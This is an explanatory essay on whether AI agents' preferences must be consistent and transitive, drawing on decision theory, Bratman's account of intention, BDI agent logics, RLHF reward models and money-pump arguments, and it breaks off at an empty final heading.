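# Must the preferences of AI agents be consistent and transitive?

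## Desires, preferences and what it means for them to be consistent

Decision theorists, economists and AI researchers usually describe an agent by its preferences, meaning which of any two options it would rather have. Preferences are usually called consistent when they rank all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. An agent with such a ranking chooses as if it gave each option a number and always picked an option with the highest number. These numbers make up a utility function, and much of the engineering of AI agents starts from one. For example, a designer writes down a reward for a game-playing program, or trains a chatbot on scores that stand in for what its users like. In both cases, the designer assumes that a single set of numbers can represent everything the agent or its users want.

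People often don't fit that picture. They want things they cannot have together, have no clear preference between some options, and sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. People disagree about whether an AI agent has to do better, and whether a model of human wants should remove these irregularities. They disagree partly because "consistent" covers several different demands, which people apply to several different states of mind.

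### Desire, preference and intention

A woman looking for a flat wants low rent, quiet, and a home near her work. Each of these is a desire, a state of wanting something in some respect. What a desire is remains controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys theories based on pleasure, judgments of goodness, attention and learning, but the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A person may not act on such a disposition if another is stronger. The woman may want quiet and still take the flat above the bar because she wants low rent more. The usual test of a desire's strength is this kind of conflict. If she believes she cannot satisfy two desires together, the stronger is the one she tends to act on, other things being equal.

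A preference compares one thing with another, as in "she prefers this flat to that one", whereas a desire can be for a single thing, as in "she wants quiet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this feature to distinguish preferences from one-place notions such as "good" or "desired". A preference in the full sense is also an overall judgement that takes everything into account. Some philosophers and economists call this a total preference, to distinguish it from partial preferences, such as preferring one flat for its rent, which are close to desires. How anyone gets from partial preferences to a total one is a real problem.

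An intention settles what a person will try to do. Once the woman intends to take a flat, she stops viewing others, gives notice and books a van. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that intentions are states of mind that cannot be reduced to combinations of desires and beliefs, and that they form parts of plans that coordinate a person's actions over time. People sometimes form an intention without a preference, by settling on one of several options that attract them equally.

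### Three demands under one name

Joint consistency is the demand that all of a set of desires, goals or intentions could come true together. The woman's desires fail this demand if the city has no flat that is cheap, quiet and close to her work, but nobody would call her irrational for that. If she intended to move into two different flats for good on the same day, knowing that she could not, something would have gone wrong in her planning. Bratman therefore required that an agent be able to carry out all its intentions together if its beliefs are true, but he did not require the same of desires.

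The demand for an order concerns comparisons, and it has two parts:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

"At least as good" means at least as good in the agent's own judgment, so the agent either prefers the option or is indifferent. The woman with clashing desires may easily meet both conditions. If she views three flats, none of which has everything she wants, she may still rank them first, second and third. So an agent's desires can be jointly inconsistent without her preferences being disorderly.

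Completeness fails when an agent has no ranking of two options, not even a tie. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap and gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple and an orange. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option becomes slightly better or worse. If the person is indifferent, adding a penny to the apple makes her prefer the apple with the penny to the orange. If she has a gap, she may still have no ranking. Without some such difference, it would not matter whether we called her attitude a gap or indifference. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap, in an agent with perfectly orthodox preferences, would not make the agent any easier to exploit.

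Some gaps in a person's preferences exist only because she hasn't learned or thought enough, and would be filled in one particular way if she did. Others could be filled in more than one way. Some may never be filled, such as the encyclopedia's example of whether someone would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps are harmless, since a person who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

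How demanding completeness is also depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts two readings. Economists of the "revealed preference" school identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that reading, preferences are automatically complete, since anyone who must choose will pick something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, so a person can pick an apple over another fruit while having no judgment about which is better. Many who hold this view deny that rationality requires completeness, though most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, still require that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without violating transitivity. The distinction matters for machines because a program that has to output one of two answers will look complete on the first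 reading, whatever goes on inside it.

Transitivity fails most obviously in a cycle, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also fail without such a cycle. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened might be offered a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she may be indifferent between the first and the second, the second and the third, and so on to the end. But she can taste the difference between the first cup and the last, and she prefers the first. Her indifference is therefore intransitive, although she never strictly prefers one cup to the next.

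The third demand is stability, which means that the agent should give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Stability is easily confused with transitivity, but an agent can have either without the other. Someone whose preferences form the same cycle every day for a year is stable but not transitive, while someone who states a transitive ranking every morning, but a different one each time, is transitive but not stable. Some authors hold that people construct their total preferences when asked for them, in which case some drift is to be expected. Drift can also look like a cycle. Suppose a researcher asks about A and B on Monday, B and C on Tuesday, and C and A on Wednesday. The three answers may form a cycle even though the person had a transitive order each day and changed it overnight.

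### From an order to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the agent finds the first option at least as good as the second. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

Give each option a number equal to how many options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Transitivity ensures that a better option's count includes everything in a worse option's count, and completeness ensures that no comparisons are missing. Conversely, numbers can't represent preferences that contain a cycle or a gap. A cycle would require A's number to be higher than B's, B's to be higher than C's, and C's to be higher than A's. A gap can't be represented because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

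Numbers of this kind are ordinal, meaning they show only how the options rank, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, −5 represent the same ranking of three options equally well. It therefore makes no sense to average them. The encyclopedia's example compares an even chance of two options with utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of two options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four options, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

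John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used preferences over lotteries to get numbers that one can average. A lottery here is an option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but her preferences fix the proportions between the gaps.

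That procedure takes for granted that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
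- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

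EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where each p is the lottery's probability of the outcome O beside it.

### What the theorems do not prove

Both results show what an agent's preferences look like if the axioms hold, but they give no reason to think that any person or machine must satisfy the axioms. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, the proof shows how a rational agent chooses only after someone has stated the axioms and argued that rationality requires them. One can accept the mathematics and reject that requirement. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, pointed out that utility needs transitivity, and argued from experiments and theory that in many economic situations no utility function could capture people's actual preferences even approximately.

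Maurice Allais raised a problem for independence in the 1950s. Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. But these people can give a reason for it, which is that only the first choice offered a sure gain that they could lose by gambling. Their preferences involve no cycles or gaps, so an agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still not maximise expected utility.

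The best-known argument that the ordering axioms are binding is that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money in a series of trades it accepts one by one. Donald Davidson gave another argument, based on meaning. He compared "preferred to" with "longer than": if length were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring it with numbers meant, and the same goes for preference. Larry Temkin's work gives a reason to doubt transitivity. Suppose speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. It is unclear why verdicts on three different matters should form a transitive ordering. John Broome would reply that a fully described car does not become more or less desirable because of what it is compared with. If the comparison really changes how the agent sees the car, then the description should include that, and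 she was not choosing among the same three options each time.

Broome rescues transitivity by describing outcomes more finely, but this needs a limit. As Gustafsson observes, if there is no restriction on how finely outcomes may be described, every apparent violation disappears under some description, and the axiom no longer rules out any behaviour. Anyone who says that an agent's preferences "must" be transitive therefore needs to explain which differences between options may count.

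### Three rankings that make a circle

Return to the flats, and call them A, B and C. On rent, the order from best to worst is A, B, C. On quiet it is B, C, A. On distance from work it is C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive. Compare the flats in pairs, though, and something odd happens:

| Pair | Rent (A-B-C) | Quiet (B-C-A) | Distance (C-A-B) | Two of the three favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
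| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

Two of the three put A over B, two put B over C, and two put C over A. This is a Condorcet cycle, which can arise even when each of the three rankings is consistent.

The same three rankings could belong to three people choosing a flat to share. Each person's preferences would then be transitive, and only the majority vote would be cyclic. If the rankings belong to three desires within one woman, whether her preferences are cyclic depends on how she combines them. If she prefers whichever of two flats is better in more respects, her preferences are cyclic. If she gives each flat two points for a first place and one for a second, every flat scores 3 and she is indifferent. If she also counts rent double, the scores are 5, 4 and 3, and she ranks the flats A, B, C.

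To use points, she would need to know how much each step down a ranking matters and how much each desire matters against the others. The three rankings do not contain that information, and an agent does not always have it. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that when only the rankings are available, no rule for combining them meets four plausible-looking conditions and also always delivers a complete and transitive result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person whose preferences are entirely orderly in each respect may still have to give up either the overall order or one of the conditions.

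### How comparisons become a reward model

The discussion so far has been about an agent's own preferences. AI developers also build models of other people's preferences, and a consistency requirement that makes sense for an agent may not make sense for such a model. If a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, an accurate model of those choices has to include the cycle, so a model that ranks the options transitively is inaccurate. It may still be useful, but that needs a separate argument.

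The most important models of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then have it write several answers to the same request and show them in pairs to human raters, who mark the one they prefer in each pair. The developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. It learns to give higher numbers to the answers raters preferred than to the ones they rejected, though it doesn't always do so. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its behavior before this stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025),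 Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

Researchers often use "reward model" and "preference model" interchangeably, as *WorldPM* (2025) notes, but the distinction is useful. A preference model predicts which of two options somebody prefers, or the probability that they prefer one to the other. A reward model is a preference model that scores each option separately and derives every comparison from those scores. It is an intermediate step between the raters and the finished chatbot, whose tendencies may match neither the raters' preferences nor the reward model's scores. Those scores always put the options in a consistent order, whatever comparisons the model was trained on. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same request A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.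 Most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no three scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

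## Bratman's argument about conflicting desires, and the software agents built on it

In 1984, Bratman separated desires from intentions using the example of a philosopher who wants to play basketball and finish a paper on the same afternoon, and knows he can't do both. Bratman argued that it isn't irrational to have both desires. But if the philosopher intended to do both, he would be open to criticism, because he would be planning something he believes is impossible.

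Some AI researchers adopted this distinction and designed agents that are allowed to want incompatible things but not to plan to do them. Such agents are not exceptions to the rule that preferences must form an order, though the reason isn't obvious.

### Why plans have to fit together

Bratman's reason is that people form intentions in advance so that they can arrange other things around them, which works only if their plans fit together. Someone who decides on Monday to fly on Friday can book a taxi to the airport, turn down a lunch invitation and tell her colleagues when she will be away. But the taxi is no use if she has also decided to spend Friday in the office. Bratman called the ability to plan a kind of universal means because it helps with goals of very different sorts.

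He distinguished two standards that a set of intentions might meet:

- Intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan that it is possible to carry out in full.
- Intentions are strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if they could all go into one plan that it is possible to carry out in full while those beliefs are true.

Someone who intends to play all afternoon and not to play at all fails even the weak standard. The philosopher who intends to play and to finish meets the weak standard, because the two descriptions don't rule out doing both, but he fails the strong one, because he believes he doesn't have time for both. Bratman held that rational intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal, since a plan has to be workable if the agent's beliefs are true.

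*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) further distinguishes intentions from desires. Even if Bratman's strongest desire is to go to the Tanner library at noon, he might still be seriously considering a concert instead. Once he intends to go to Tanner, he stops considering the concert unless he learns something new, and he starts looking up buses. An intention therefore settles some questions and raises others. If he had two incompatible intentions, each would rule out steps he needed to take to carry out the other.

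Bratman rejected a simpler explanation of the norm. Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman held that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If so, inconsistent intentions are bad simply because they involve inconsistent beliefs. Bratman replied with the case of a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows how absent-minded he gets on his bike. He still intends to stop, though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

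Requiring only that the person think success more likely than not causes a different problem. Suppose someone gives herself a 60% chance of getting to the bank today and, independently, a 60% chance of getting to the library. Her chance of doing both is 36%. She could then intend each errand but not intend to do both, and Bratman thought rational intentions should be able to combine into larger plans. He therefore based the norm on coordination and did not make any belief in success part of intending.

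### Trying for two things at once

People sometimes pursue two goals that they know to be incompatible, and they may be right to. Bratman's example is a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. Both games are hard, and he doubts that he will hit either target. There is a reward for hitting either one, but he knows that the games are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same time.

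Playing both games can be the sensible choice. Suppose each of his shots has an independent 20% chance of being good, and he gets nothing if both are good. His chance of the reward is 20% if he plays one game and 32% if he plays both, since the probability of exactly one good shot is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8.

Suppose he hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to. Bratman thought it clear that he hit it intentionally. On what Bratman called the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally also intended to do it, so the man must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying equally hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would not be strongly consistent, and he would be irrational. He isn't irrational, so Bratman concluded that the Simple View is false. The man intended to try for each target,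 or to hit each if he could, but he did not intend outright to hit either.

A defender of the Simple View could say that the norm covers only plans for the future, whereas the man is acting now. Bratman answered that present intentions are often parts of a plan for the whole day, and that we expect beliefs about the present to be as consistent as beliefs about the future. A defender could also say that the reward gives the man a good reason to break the norm. Bratman answered that it gives him a reason to try for both targets, which he can do without intending to hit both. Finally, a defender could say that the man intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit that particular one. Bratman thought this description too weak, because the man watched each target separately, adjusted his aim to it, and stopped when he saw he had hit that particular target.

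The norm becomes empty if we can redescribe every sensible pursuit of incompatible goals as mere trying, because no sensible person will ever break it. Bratman offered a way to distinguish intending from merely trying, based on the agent's other plans. Someone who intends to hit target 1 treats that as settled and rules out whatever would conflict with it, including hitting target 2. The man at the machines rules out neither hit, so we have some evidence, independent of our wish to call him rational, that he intends neither.

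### Whether inconsistent intentions are always a mistake

Some philosophers accept Bratman's account of what plans are for but reject his norm, citing choices with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a raffle ticket is certain to win either a bicycle or a kayak, but not both, and there is no other way to get either. A woman intends to get the bicycle and also the kayak, knowing that at least one of these intentions will fail. She can still easily decide what to do, because buying the ticket is the best step towards each.

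Consistent intentions, meanwhile, can leave a person with no action that is best for all of them. A shopper with £10 intends to get a book and intends to get a record, and each costs £10. The shop also sells a £10 lottery ticket with a small chance of winning both. Her intentions are jointly consistent, because she might win. But she can make sure of either item only by buying it, and she can't afford both. The critics would therefore replace Bratman's norm with one requiring that some available action be a best choice for every intention the agent has.

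Bratman's point about the reward applies to the raffle too. The woman need only intend to buy the ticket, and she can hope for the bicycle and the kayak without intending to get either. If people can intend only their own actions, and each intention is achievable by itself, then the two norms never conflict. But in later work on shared activity, Bratman allowed people to intend things they don't fully control, such as two friends painting a house together. For intentions like these, the critics may be right that joint consistency is the wrong test when outcomes are uncertain.

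Niko Kolodny's objection goes further. In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), he denied that there is any special norm of consistency among intentions. On this kind of view, a man who intends both to play and to finish goes wrong only because his reasons don't support both intentions, and the mismatch itself is no further fault. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman traced the challenge back to Hugh McCann and Joseph Raz, and borrowed Kolodny's phrase "psychic tidiness" for what a concern with consistency might amount to.

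Bratman conceded that the benefits of being the kind of agent who plans don't fully explain why someone should avoid inconsistency on a particular day when it would do no harm. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argued that there is normally a further reason to avoid it, because consistent intentions are part of governing oneself. A man who intends both to play and to finish has no settled position on what to do with his afternoon, so nothing in him can count as directing it. The point extends beyond single afternoons because almost everything we do intentionally belongs to some longer plan, as Bratman observed in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017).

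This reply may also imply that ambivalence is a fault, since a person torn between two desires might seem to have no settled position either. The basketball example was supposed to show that ambivalence isn't a fault, though Harry Frankfurt did regard it as a disease of the will. Bratman's defenders can say that a man who has decided to write, while still wishing he could play, knows what he is doing with his afternoon. That seems right to me only for people who have decided, but perhaps Bratman needs it to hold only for them.

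Designers of machines mostly don't need to settle this dispute. If a delivery robot schedules two trips but can make only one, a customer doesn't get a parcel, and that is reason enough to have the robot check its plans for conflicts.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, questioned whether human intentions are anything more than desires and beliefs. On his account, a person intends an outcome if she desires it, believes that a suitable situation will arise in which some behavior of hers would make it more likely, and is disposed to act on that desire and belief in that situation without further deliberation. The strength of her motivation to act is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of satisfying it.

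Sinhababu argues that people rarely form incompatible intentions because they have beliefs about what they are going to do. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike believes that at noon he will intend to go to Tanner and will go. Even if he doesn't yet want to go, he won't make other plans for noon, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. People do sometimes have incompatible intentions, such as being at a film from six to eight and at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu thinks these are rare for the same reason that contradictory beliefs are rare.

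The absent-minded cyclist is a harder case for this explanation. He doesn't believe that he will stop at the bookstore, so no such belief can keep him from making a plan that conflicts with stopping. Sinhababu's conditions also give a different result for the linked video games. The player wants to hit each target, thinks that aiming will help, and acts accordingly, so he meets the conditions for intending to hit both. He would then have incompatible intentions without being worse off.

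Still, Sinhababu was describing how human minds work and said he was not giving an account of rational action, so Bratman's norm could hold even if Sinhababu is right. Sinhababu also granted that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires.

### Conflicting desires with and without a cycle

Bratman's thesis concerns which things an agent can have together, not how the agent ranks them. The philosopher prefers finishing the paper to playing basketball, and playing to doing neither. He also prefers finishing to doing neither, so his preferences are complete and transitive. Assigning 5 to finishing, 3 to playing and 0 to neither gives a utility function for them. His desires to play and to finish still conflict, because he cannot do both.

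The desires conflict because the afternoon is too short for him to do both. If he had twice as long, the conflict would disappear, but he would have no reason to change his ranking of the original three options.

Uncertainty doesn't alter this. Suppose he is 90% sure of getting a game if he goes to the court and only 50% sure of finishing the paper if he stays at his desk. By Sinhababu's formula, the force behind playing is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the force behind writing is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so he goes to play. Each action still gets a single number, and preferences that follow fixed numbers can't form a cycle. The numbers may change, though. Sinhababu points out that vivid images strengthen a desire, so the philosopher might settle down to write and then change his mind on hearing a ball bounce outside. That would make his preferences unstable rather than intransitive.

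So the rationality of conflicting desires doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rational. Bratman's norm for intentions doesn't rule them out either. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can pick A, intend only that, and be strongly consistent. If it then sticks to its plan, it may avoid some of the losing trades that people usually cite against cyclic preferences.

Conflict can produce a cycle, though, if the agent settles it by majority vote among three desires, as in the example of the flats. With only two desires, strict preferences can't form a cycle, because an option beats another only if both desires favor it. But ties can still make the agent's preferences intransitive or incomplete. Suppose that the philosopher could also spend the afternoon visiting a friend, and that one desire ranks finishing first, then playing, then visiting, while the other ranks playing first,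 then visiting, then finishing. Both favor playing over visiting, but they disagree about finishing against each of the others. The conflict leaves open how he should treat these disagreements. If he treats them as indifference, his preferences are intransitive, because visiting is as good as finishing and finishing is as good as playing, but visiting is worse than playing. If he treats them as preferential gaps, his preferences are transitive but incomplete.

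### Belief, desire and intention in software

Researchers who wanted to program agents with Bratman's kind of planning had to specify how beliefs, desires and intentions constrain one another. Agent designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gave an early formal treatment, meant both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) offered an alternative.

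Cohen and Levesque disagreed with Rao and Georgeff about whether intention is a basic state. Cohen and Levesque defined it in terms of beliefs and goals, so that an intention is roughly a goal that the agent keeps until certain conditions hold. Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman in treating intention as basic. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, observes that logics of agency in general divide on this question.

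Rao and Georgeff let desires conflict, but they required goals to be consistent. They defined a goal as a desire that the agent has chosen and believes is achievable. The agent's intentions must be compatible with its goals.

To make this precise, they represented each way the world might be as a tree. The trunk is the past and the branches are the futures still open. An agent that is unsure what the world is like has several trees, one for each possibility. Each tree must contain a smaller tree with only futures that fit the agent's goals, and that tree must contain another, possibly smaller still, with only futures that fit its intentions.

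At noon, the philosopher has three branches in front of him. He plays on one, finishes the paper on another, and does neither on the third. He may desire both to play and to finish. If he makes finishing his goal, he prunes the tree to the branches on which he finishes. If there are several, such as one where he works at home and one where he goes to the library, he can prune again by choosing the library, which gives him an intention. Under Bratman's strong consistency, put in terms of trees, he can't intend both to play and to finish, because every branch left in the smallest tree would have to contain both, and no branch in the original tree does.

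He may, however, have one goal that playing remain possible and another that finishing remain possible. A tree with one branch where he plays and another where he finishes satisfies both goals. This seems a fair description of someone who hasn't decided yet.

Cohen and Levesque got consistency in a simpler way. Each of their possible worlds is a single, unbranching line of events, and the worlds that fit the agent's goals are some of the worlds it believes possible. All its goals therefore come true together in at least one world it believes possible. But whatever the agent believes to be inevitable also becomes one of its goals, since it holds in every world the agent can choose from. Rao and Georgeff objected that an agent shouldn't have the goal that the earth be round. Nor should a woman who wants a tooth filled, and believes it will hurt, therefore want the pain. Rao and Georgeff's own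 system avoids this for both goals and intentions. Cohen and Levesque's agents can also avoid *intending* the side effects they foresee, so the objection applies mainly to what their theory counts as a goal.

Bratman had made a similar point about a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. The runner doesn't usually intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he doesn't look for ways to do it. An agent's intentions must be consistent with its beliefs, but it needn't intend everything it believes will follow from its actions.

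Rao and Georgeff also described how firmly an agent might hold on to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded one gives up when the intention no longer fits its goals. None of these rules determines which of its conflicting desires the agent turns into goals. The formal language has operators for beliefs, goals and intentions, but none for desires the agent has yet to choose between.

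### One example through the filter

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, gave a rule for choosing among goals that may conflict. Their agent has a list of goals, which Rao and Georgeff would call desires, in order of priority. It goes down the list and selects each goal that it can achieve together with those it has already selected. The selected goals serve as its intentions. The others stay on the list in case they become possible later.

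The rule is easy to state with sets. A path is one complete way the future might go. Let C be the set of paths that the agent currently thinks possible, and let Gₙ be the set of those on which its nth goal comes true. For each goal in turn:

- If some path lies in both C and Gₙ, replace C with the paths that lie in both.
- If no path lies in both, leave C as it is and mark the goal inactive.

C always contains at least one path, so the agent always thinks it possible for all its active goals to come true in the same future.

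In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that each is possible by itself, but that getting a PhD would prevent her from being either rich or happy. Then she goes bankrupt, and being rich becomes impossible.

| Priority | Goal | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is impossible |
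| 2 | Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with being rich | Active |
| 3 | Be happy | Active, because it fits with being rich | Inactive, because it conflicts with the PhD |

At first she intends to be rich and happy. Afterwards she intends to get the PhD and has given up on being happy, although happiness is no less possible than before. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that this differs from Bratman's picture, in which people with limited time to think keep their intentions without reconsidering every question whenever something changes. Their agent recomputes everything at every step. They call her idealized and accept that one could accuse her of wasting resources.

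This agent has a utility function even though her desires conflict. A path gets 4 points if she is rich on it, 2 if she gets the PhD, and 1 if she is happy, and its utility is the total. Before the bankruptcy, the best possible path makes her rich and happy and scores 5, while the PhD alone would score 2. Afterwards, the PhD scores 2 and happiness scores 1. The filter picks the path with the most points in both cases, and it would do so whichever goals conflicted, because each goal is worth more than all the goals ranked below it combined.

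The filter can go wrong with other numbers. Suppose the PhD came first on the list and was worth 5, while being rich was worth 4 and being happy 3. The filter would choose the PhD and drop the other two, which are worth 7 together. Khan and Lespérance say that their agent maximizes her utility, but this is true only if a higher goal outweighs any number of lower ones.

The filter keeps her intentions consistent, and the list orders them. Khan and Lespérance assumed that the list was totally ordered, with one goal at each level, and defended this assumption against an earlier model by Steven Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka that allowed ties. In that model, an agent's chosen goals could change after an event that had no bearing on them, because the model broke a tie differently the second time. If the list is only partly ordered, the agent may find several sets of goals it could pursue, none better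 than the others, and its designer has to add a rule for choosing one.

Programmers had not necessarily adopted even the consistency requirement. Khan and Lespérance wrote in 2010 that they knew of no agent programming language that kept an agent's chosen goals consistent. One language, CAN-PLAN, let an agent search for a complete way to carry out a plan before starting it. But it searched for each plan separately, so an agent could adopt two plans that each worked alone but interfered with each other.

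## The trader with cyclic preferences

Bratman's norm doesn't rule out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual objection to them is that a dealer could take all the agent's money.

Suppose the agent owns A and 100 units of money, and will pay one unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. The dealer makes three offers:

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it owns afterwards |
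|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | It prefers C to A | C and 99 units |
| B in exchange for C | It prefers B to C | B and 98 units |
| A in exchange for B | It prefers A to B | A and 97 units |

The agent has A again but is three units poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has A and one unit left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson traces the example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In his retelling, a new professor weighing rank against salary keeps paying a dean $20 to exchange one contract for another, and ends up $60 poorer with the contract she was first offered.

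The pump works only if the agent will pay something. An agent might prefer C to A and still refuse to give up a penny for it. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough price won't reverse the preference. The price can be in anything the agent cares about. The dealer needs to charge only once. If the swaps to C and B are free and the swap back to A costs one unit, the agent still pays for something it could have kept.

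### An agent that looks ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who knows the whole series of trades in advance can avoid the loss by backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the end and reasoning back to the start. Suppose only the swap from B to A costs money. If the agent had B, it would pay to get A, so trading C for B would eventually leave it with A, minus the payment. It prefers C to that, so it would keep C. Trading A for C would therefore leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it makes that one free swap and stops.

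In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that catches an agent of this kind, by having the dealer repeat any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. But the agent has to assume that it would choose sensibly even after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, conceded that this is implausible, since an agent that has just chosen irrationally may have reason to doubt its next choice too. They designed a simpler pump to avoid the problem. The agent again starts with A, and knows from the beginning that the dealer will make these offers in order:

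1. Pay one unit to keep A, with no further offers.
2. If the agent refuses to pay, swap A for B at no cost, with no further offers.
3. If it also refuses B, swap A for C at no cost.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing every offer. But if the dealer offered C, the agent would accept, because it prefers C to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the agent prefers A minus one unit to B, so it pays.

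Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay were rational. The agent would then still be rational when the dealer offered B. If refusing B were also rational, the agent would expect to take C next. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and it would take B. Since it prefers paying for A to having B, refusing to pay can't be rational either.

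A longer series of offers can cost the agent over a million dollars. The dealer first offers to let it keep A for $1,000,000.02, then offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and continues round the cycle, lowering the price by a cent each time, until the last offer is C for a cent. If the agent will always pay a cent more for the option it prefers, it accepts the first offer. Few people's preferences would stay that steady with so much at stake, but a small loss is enough for the argument.

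Some philosophers continued to say that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) named two recent examples and explained the pump again using only words of one syllable.

### What the argument assumes

The agent must know the whole series in advance and keep the same preferences throughout. If the dealer knew something the agent didn't, the loss might show only that the agent was badly informed. Gustafsson also relies on three more contestable principles:

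- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still get, and not on offers that have passed.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The last principle explains why Gustafsson isn't troubled by the thought that nobody will ever meet such a dealer. He thinks there is no rational luck, so an agent can't be rational merely because no one happens to exploit it. This is a reasonable claim about rationality, but it doesn't help predict how much money an agent will lose.

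### From no cycles to a full order

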